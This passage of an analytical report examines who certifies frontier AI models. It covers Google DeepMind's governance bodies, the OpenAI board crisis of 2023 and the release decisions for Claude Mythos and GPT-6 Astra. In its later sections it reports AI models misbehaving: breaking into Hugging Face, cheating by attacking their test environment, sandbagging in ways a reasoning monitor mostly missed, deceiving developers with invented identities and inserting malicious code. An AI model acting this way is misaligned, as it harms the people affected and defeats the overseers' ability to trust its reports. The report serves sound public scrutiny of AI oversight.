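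Version 2.0 allowed both councils to approve response plans, which seems to go beyond the advisory role described above. Perhaps the councils approved safety plans while the Launch Review forum approved releases, or perhaps the same people sat on all three. Google does not appear to have published anything that confirms either explanation, or a full list of any of these bodies' members.

The chairs may also have changed since March. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, became the division's senior vice president. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind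 to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists.

According to DIGITIMES, some people inside the company worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. It could in principle do the opposite, since the team would no longer belong to the division whose models it examines. But its new managers also have to defend Google's products to governments, so an alarming finding would be awkward for them too.

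### No guardian above Alphabet

All five bodies ultimately answer to Alphabet's board and shareholders. Sundar Pichai runs both Google and Alphabet, and no published rule prevents him from reversing a council's decision. The board can overrule or replace him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of shareholder votes between them, so they can replace the board.

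Nobody in this hierarchy has a legal duty to put safety ahead of profit. Alphabet has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or of the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, and no body whose job is to demand that a model be delayed when shareholders would rather release it. Its directors could hold back a model, and a Delaware court would probably not stop them. Alphabet can also afford a delay more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

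DeepMind's founders tried to create such a body before they joined Google. When Google bought their company in 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a formal agreement would put this board in control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it. That would have given the board more power than Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's committee have today. But Google never published a list of the board's members, and no version of the Frontier Safety Framework gives the board a role.

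The founders also sought legal independence. DeepMind's leaders told staff at a 2017 retreat in Scotland that they planned to separate from Google, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021 after years of negotiation. According to the Journal, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would instead review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

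DeepMind had little bargaining power. It was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 its parent company had written off £1.1 billion of its debt. Independence has become even less likely since 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and made the combined division responsible for Gemini. If DeepMind became independent now, Google would be giving up the technology behind many of its own products.

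No public official could protect DeepMind's ethics board the way two attorneys general later protected OpenAI's nonprofit. The board's terms were private, so outsiders could not tell whether Google had broken them.

### What Google's safety reports show

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Google had committed at a summit in Seoul the year before to being open about how it assessed its most capable models. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, which outside experts called thin, and later published a fuller account.

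In an August 2025 letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Version 2.0 of the framework, in force at the time, required approval of a safety case only before general availability. Google could apparently have offered the public a model that had crossed a threshold without that approval, as long as the release was labeled "experimental." Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed a threshold, so the model did not need the approval anyway. Version 3.0 closed this gap that September.

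Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close enough to its hacking threshold to set off an alert. Under version 2.0, one or more governance bodies then had to approve a response plan. Google said it was putting a plan in place that included more frequent tests, but it didn't disclose which council had approved the plan or whether anyone had asked for changes. Its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models described the Responsibility and Safety Council in general terms, as a body that reviews test results and informs decisions about release, which again suggests that the council's role is advisory.

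Google's later reports contain far more evidence about the models. Google writes in its *Progress Report* that it published its reasons for judging Gemini 3 safe to deploy and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to more than 90 pages and covers safeguards, outside testing and the risk of losing control of the model. It finds that AI has automated parts of AI research without significantly speeding up the whole process. This evidence helps outsiders judge the model, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers argued for weeks or approved the release at once.

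### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Three other American developers published frameworks in 2025. Microsoft came closest to identifying who decides, giving the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme or their delegates. Meta left approval to an unspecified "leadership team", which could also ask for more tests or safeguards. xAI, which makes the Grok models, planned to make particular staff responsible for particular risks, but did not identify anyone who had to approve a release. None of the three gave anyone outside management the power to refuse approval.

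### The two-week case at Google DeepMind

In the two-week case, Google's staff would first have to decide whether the model had reached a biological threshold. These thresholds apply to a model that "provides" dangerous help, and the framework has no rule for cases of doubt. Cautious staff could argue that the model had at least reached the lower threshold for significant harm, which would require approval before release. If they lost that argument, the framework would not require anyone to review the safeguards.

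Staff could keep using the model in the meantime, and the unmonitored training runs could continue, because neither would need the governance function's approval.

The Launch Review forum would presumably decide on the release. Because the filter would be barely tested, the forum would have little basis for calling the remaining risk acceptable, so it could reasonably give the safety staff their six weeks. It could also allow a small release to trusted customers, for which Google may skip the full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk. The sales staff could point to the recent example of Gemini 4 Argon, which Google first offered to vetted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

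The case for waiting could weaken once the rival launched, because Google would then have a public model to compare with its own. If the rival's model proved just as dangerous and less well protected, the forum could decide that Google's release would add little risk, and it could act on that decision without anyone else's signature.

If the forum approved a general release despite the safety staff's objections, the staff could use the escalation procedures that Google mentions but does not describe. They might reach Legg's council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Pichai, but only Pichai clearly has the authority to stop the launch. The Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council could also hear of the dispute, but they could only make a recommendation as council members. To order a delay, they would have to persuade the rest of Alphabet's board within the fortnight.

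The forum might instead refuse to match the rival when Pichai wants to. Google has not published whether he would need the forum's consent, whether he would have to record his reasons for overruling it, or whether Alphabet's board would find out.

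## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was set to return, and three of the four were leaving the board. No other governing body at a frontier AI company has publicly used so much of its power, so people who disagree about who should certify models all cite the episode.

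### What the board could do

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm that had raised billions from investors. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" when it announced Altman's dismissal. The nonprofit's directors had to serve the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and investors could neither elect nor remove them. The independent directors, who made up half of the board before the dismissal, held no shares in OpenAI.

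Few people dispute that this board had the authority to dismiss Altman. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a rival AI company, later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

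The directors could presumably have held back a model too, but OpenAI had not published any procedure for doing so. It published its first Preparedness Framework a month after the crisis. OpenAI's main formal check on new models was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had established the DSB's processes in 2021. They had also agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in other products.

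The board needed a majority to use any of its powers, and it had six members that November. Three of them ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

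Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's case, he said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). That happened only after several directors left in quick succession. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, counts three departed allies whom Altman could have replaced with other allies. Altman could therefore have made himself almost impossible to dismiss without changing OpenAI's legal documents. The board's independence depended on who held its seats, as did the Long-Term Benefit Trust's majority at Anthropic in 2026.

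### From dismissal to return

**Friday 17 November.** In OpenAI's announcement, the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid" with it and said this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, expecting him to stay on as an executive, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) repeated a report that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research.

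**Saturday 18 November.** The directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever thought this happened on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, and did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. McCauley later testified that directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

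**Sunday 19 November.** Murati tried to bring Altman back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, making him OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research team.

On **Monday 20 November**, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2023). In an open letter, they said they might join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. He testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

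The employees also had money at stake. Press reports at the time described a plan to let staff sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. The letter does not show how many people signed out of loyalty, how many because they thought the board had behaved badly, and how many to protect their savings. Sutskever, who also held shares, testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

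On Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the news was public by Wednesday morning. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever lost his seat. Shear called the outcome "the pathway that maximized safety".

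The departing directors got some of what they wanted. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the new board commissioned an outside review. But Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months later.

### Why the directors dismissed him

The directors have consistently said the problem was a lack of trust. In December 2023, Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. Toner also said it was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

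Toner and McCauley gave more detail when they testified in Musk's case. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as describing "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause, that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said that Altman's conduct had caused repeated crises and that senior staff had begun to copy his dishonesty. She had joined the board in 2018, hopeful about a structure built "to resist pressure from investors". But she said that structure required executives to keep the board informed, and that by late 2023 the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

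Much of the independent directors' evidence came from Sutskever. At their request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. He sent it only to the three of them, as a disappearing email. Sutskever testified that he did not send Altman a copy because Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

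One accusation against Altman involved Toner, a board member. In October 2023, she published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's summary of an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, although McCauley had not said this. If Hagey is right, Altman was using a false statement to try to remove a director who was supposed to oversee him. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported Toner's removal.

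The memo was long, but its evidence was weak. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. She had also passed on another executive's claims about why Altman had left an earlier job, and Sutskever repeated them without asking that executive. He did not interview the other people whose experiences he described, and when a lawyer asked him why, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain witnesses, but he did not know whether they had.

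The accusations may still have been true. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati later made some of them herself under oath, saying that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth. But in November 2023 the directors relied largely on one executive's collection of another executive's messages.

### What the board heard about safety reviews

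Four of the directors' complaints are relevant to certification because they concern launches the board did not know about or reviews Altman allegedly misreported.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the directors had learned of it on Twitter. Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI released a dangerous new model without the directors' knowledge. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about oversight, because the directors had no chance to object to a launch that brought the model to a mass public and changed OpenAI's business.

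Another complaint is about GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, says that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Of the four complaints, this one is the most relevant to certification, because a director who believed the DSB had approved all three would have had no reason to ask about the other two.

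The complaint about India also involves Microsoft, which tested GPT-4 there without the DSB's approval. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. The model ran inside a version of Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft began offering the new Bing more widely, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it wanted to escape its limits and was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the same chatbot months earlier. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* pointed out that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the Indian test.

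It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to Altman. Mowshowitz writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, while the summary of Hagey's reporting describes the test as Microsoft's and faults Altman for his silence. Either way, the DSB failed at its basic task, since one of the two companies that created it tested a new model on the public without its approval. OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft, but they could have demanded an explanation if they had known. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

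The last complaint concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released to developers in early November 2023. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (DSB). Sutskever had included the Turbo episode in his memo, with screenshots from Murati. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he admitted that, in hindsight, he had not known whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misreported.

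Musk's lawyers went further, accusing Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others it did not need one. Schizer, asked to assume this was true, said no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The public evidence supports a narrower claim, that Altman misreported legal advice to Murati. She has sworn that he did, and she would know what he told her. It is still uncertain whether OpenAI skipped a review that its own rules required. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Altman, thinks that leaving Turbo out of the process was not a crazy decision and that the real offence was the false statement about the legal advice.

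The directors might not have learned much even from an accurate report that the DSB had approved something. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman denied the general charge of dishonesty under oath in May 2026. He rejected the testimony that portrayed him that way and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When he rejoined the board in 2024, he had apologized for his manner without changing his account of the facts. He said then that he believed a former director was harming OpenAI, but that he should have handled the situation with more grace.

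The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). The case was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and Musk's donations, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors in 2023.

The only formal inquiry into that question came from WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired in December 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report.

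WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was moving, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. The directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor added that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

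Both sides can cite these findings. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which weakens the theory that the directors were hiding a dispute about dangerous technology. But this conclusion concerns what the directors believed. The summary does not address whether Altman had actually been less than candid, and does not mention the DSB, GPT-4 or India.

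Taylor and Summers chose WilmerHale and oversaw its review (OpenAI, 2023). Both had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should be removed would have reopened the crisis they had been appointed to end. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. Outsiders cannot judge it either without the full report.

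### Was this a test of certification?

The board's dismissal of Altman was not, in the narrow sense, a decision about whether a model was safe enough to train or release. Nobody was asking the board to approve a model that November. GPT-4 Turbo was already out, and the directors did not try to withdraw it, delay another release or stop a training run. Toner and WilmerHale agree that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. Mowshowitz also argues that Altman's allies, to discredit the board, spread the story that a safety faction was trying to destroy the company.

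So we cannot infer from the crisis what happens when a board tells a company to wait six weeks. Directors who delay a model can justify the decision with evidence about the model, such as the barely tested filter in the two-week case. In November 2023, the directors gave employees only one sentence about candour to justify removing a popular leader.

The crisis did, however, test whether the board could get accurate information from executives, which certification depends on. A part-time board cannot test a model itself, so it must rely on executives to report test and review findings accurately. If Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements when it had approved one, they could not have judged those enhancements properly, however much authority they had. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit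 arm, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

This also reconciles two seemingly conflicting statements. The directors could have had no objection to any particular product's safety and still have concluded that they could not oversee safety under Altman.

### Why the directors lost

One explanation is that directors charged with protecting a nonprofit's mission cannot defeat employees and investors who act together. The nonprofit's directors controlled OpenAI's legal structure, but most of the company's value depended on the knowledge and skills of employees who could leave. Microsoft could hire them and give them the computing power to continue their work. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever,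 Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

Sutskever accepted that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but thought it plainly untrue that week. In practice, the directors' power to destroy OpenAI also did not let them stop the work. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building similar models at an ordinary company, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them.

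Another explanation is that this particular board was at fault. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. The directors made Murati interim chief executive without telling her why they had dismissed Altman, even though she had supplied much of the evidence. Within two days she was trying to bring him back. According to Mowshowitz, the directors said so little in public partly to protect her as a source, but he points out that this does not explain why they said nothing to her. The talks with Anthropic, which began only after the dismissal, also suggest that the directors had no settled plan for running the company.

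The directors acted in secret because they feared that Altman would defeat them if he found out. But the secrecy stopped them from checking the memo's claims, hearing his side or winning over the executives they would need. They could have hired an outside law firm to investigate before they voted. An investigation might have leaked, but it would have given them findings they could publish without naming Murati.

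Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the week. The board's silence helps explain why it lost almost the entire staff in three days. Microsoft's offer let employees threaten to leave without risking their careers, which helps explain why losing them was decisive. A better-prepared board might have kept Murati and divided the staff, but nobody can tell from this one case whether that would have been enough.

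The aftermath can also be read in more than one way. Fried and Reiter regard the episode as guardians defeating their own purpose, and Fried told Gioino that the directors who cared about safety had gone, along with leading researchers who shared their concerns. Some evidence supports him. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI more capable than people, left in May 2024, complaining that management had not given the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team (Fortune, 2024). Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. She left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team too.

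But Sutskever, the best-known of those who left, testified that he did so because he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company. Campbell also described a gradual shift from research towards commercial products during her years at OpenAI, which may have led people to leave regardless of what the board did. OpenAI's nonprofit now has a committee with specific powers over releases, which the 2023 board did not have. The crisis may have contributed to both the departures and the pressure for a better committee.

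### What the three views can take from it

Those who want company officers to decide can point out that the directors did not foresee how employees would react and relied on claims they had not checked. People who understood OpenAI's daily work might have avoided both mistakes. Yet Sutskever and Murati, who were among the dismissal's main advocates or at least supplied the case for it, were senior officers themselves, so the crisis was not simply a revolt by outsiders. And if even some of the claims about the DSB are true, officers bypassed or misreported their own safety process when nobody else could check. A published policy only helps if someone can find out whether the officers are following it.

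Supporters of guardians can use the November 2023 crisis to design a stronger body, though they cannot count it as a success. A stronger body would get test results directly from the staff who produced them, so the chief executive could not misreport them. It could delay one model without dismissing anyone, and it would have lawyers and technical advisers before a crisis began. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already delay a model, but neither it nor Anthropic's trust is known to get test results directly from the staff.

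Toner and McCauley concluded that governments must regulate AI companies. A regulator would not have needed the staff's support, and employees could not have escaped its rules by moving to Microsoft, because the rules would have applied there too. But a regulator that relied on OpenAI's own reports could have been misled in the same way as the board. To do better, it would need the power to question staff, obtain records and penalize executives who gave it false information.

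## What has been delayed, restricted or withheld, and by whom

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide many times whether to release a model since 2023, when OpenAI's directors made a different kind of decision by dismissing Sam Altman. The companies have released some models only with extra safeguards, sold one to a few chosen customers, delayed others and shelved one. Critics think the companies approved some other models too easily.

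### Two precautions in 2025

In the two-week case, the experts cannot agree whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had it with ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Both companies treated their models as though they had crossed the threshold, and both released them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model. In one trial, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had outlined in October 2024, for the first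 time. They included filters that check requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring for anything the filters miss, and a procedure for quickly blocking new ways around the safeguards.

Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) then in force, the decision belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). In research Anthropic published in January 2025, an earlier version of the filters added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model and made it refuse roughly 0.4% more of ordinary users' requests. Anthropic's executives were willing to accept such drawbacks on uncertain evidence, but they did not give up a product, which would have been a larger sacrifice because it meant losing the sales. Eight days before the launch, the company had also made the security half of the standard easier to meet.

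OpenAI had prepared for a similar decision in June 2025, when it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was building. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Axios's *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes the June announcement as a warning that the July rating confirmed. Under OpenAI's usual procedure, the release decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

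The precaution has since become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored above the warning level on three of four biology tests for the High threshold, though two of the three may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI again treated the model as High but noted that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. This probably took much less effort than in 2025, because the company had already built most of the safeguards.

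### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in April 2026 by not putting a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

The RSP has no cybersecurity threshold, so it did not require this restriction. Management imposed it at its own discretion, and there is no public sign that the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) pressed for it. The case therefore supports the view that officers can show restraint without a rule or an oversight body forcing them to. But different officers, or the same officers under more financial pressure, could have sold the model to everyone without breaking the policy.

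The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. So Anthropic was responding to a real change, even if the size of the danger was debatable.

Anthropic gave up about two months of ordinary sales before it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A limited release also benefits a company commercially by advertising the model's power and giving important customers early access. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) recalls that OpenAI held back an early GPT model in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous. OpenAI released that model in full before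 the end of that year.

### The two delays that Kolter described

In all these cases, the people who held something back also ran the company. The best evidence that anyone else has done so is testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board. He testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

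Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. Neither delay can have involved GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI did not raise the alarm about that model until August. One publicly known delay does fall in the right period. In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model, saying it needed more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in early August. The SSC may have asked for that delay, but no public evidence links the committee to it.

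The wording also leaves it unclear whether the committee used its power to halt a release. A committee that "sort of formally" requests a delay may be politely ordering one, or it may be making a request that management can refuse. Management agreed both times, so neither case shows which it was.

The absence of pushback can also be read in two ways. Executives may accept that the committee has the final word, or the committee may have asked only for delays short enough that nobody minded. Kolter had some reason to prefer the first reading, since OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and a working nonprofit committee helped that defence. But the testimony was under oath, and OpenAI's own staff could easily have contradicted a false claim about formal requests.

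Even with these gaps, the testimony fits the idea that guardians can keep their positions more easily after small refusals than after drastic ones. The SSC apparently held up two models, and its chair was still in place months later. In contrast, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left the board within days, and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's eventually lost or gave up their seats.

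### GPT-6 Astra is paused, then released

OpenAI's longest interruption began in July 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped all research-cluster runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work project by project to decide what could safely resume. On 7 August, the company also announced a pause in some work on Astra, a different model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

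So the interruption had two causes, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but admitted that the break-in had made them more urgent, according to Fortune. The company was by then under heavy public criticism, so the pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than one that nobody outside the company was demanding.

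The evidence that Astra could carry out cyberattacks was strong. The model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it but giving it no ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

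Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for hacking ability, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest and did not break into any fully hardened target. The framework's definition of Critical depends on attacks against well-defended systems, so OpenAI could have cited these results to justify leaving Astra at High, but it chose the stricter rating.

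When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the stricter rating no longer threatened the launch. The finding of 7 August had threatened it because the safeguards did not yet exist.

OpenAI's earlier posts did not say who decided, but the system card, published with the model on 3 September, partly does. According to the card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient, which is OpenAI's ordinary procedure. This account does not mention a role for the SSC, which may still have reviewed the release separately.

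OpenAI also staggered the release of GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, but Anthropic made ordinary customers wait about two months.

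OpenAI says it incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the interruption but has given no figure. Experts estimated for Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, but that estimate excludes the pause. Work on products for customers continued throughout, so the company lost research time rather than existing sales. OpenAI expects the new monitors to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work by mistake.

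### Was the release of Astra a mistake?

OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer than the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

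The system card also gives a serious reason to doubt certifications based on tests, because a model might do badly on purpose without being caught. Testers told Astra to do this and hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes on one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and none on a set of programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch the model doing this on its own initiative. However, Astra did it only when told to, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden reasoning in complicated tasks.

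OpenAI revised the card on 9 September, six days after the launch, adding that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Astra in simulated settings. Jackson reports that the institute found the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which might explain some of this behaviour. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for such tests, still found the results concerning, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

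These results conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. They do not settle whether the company should have refused the release, because the tests measured different behaviour and OpenAI was relying on its monitors as well as the model's training. But they suggest that the SAG and Altman, or his delegate, approved the model with incomplete information about how it behaved.

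### GPT-6.1 Astra is shelved

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes these as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised task and reported what it had done.

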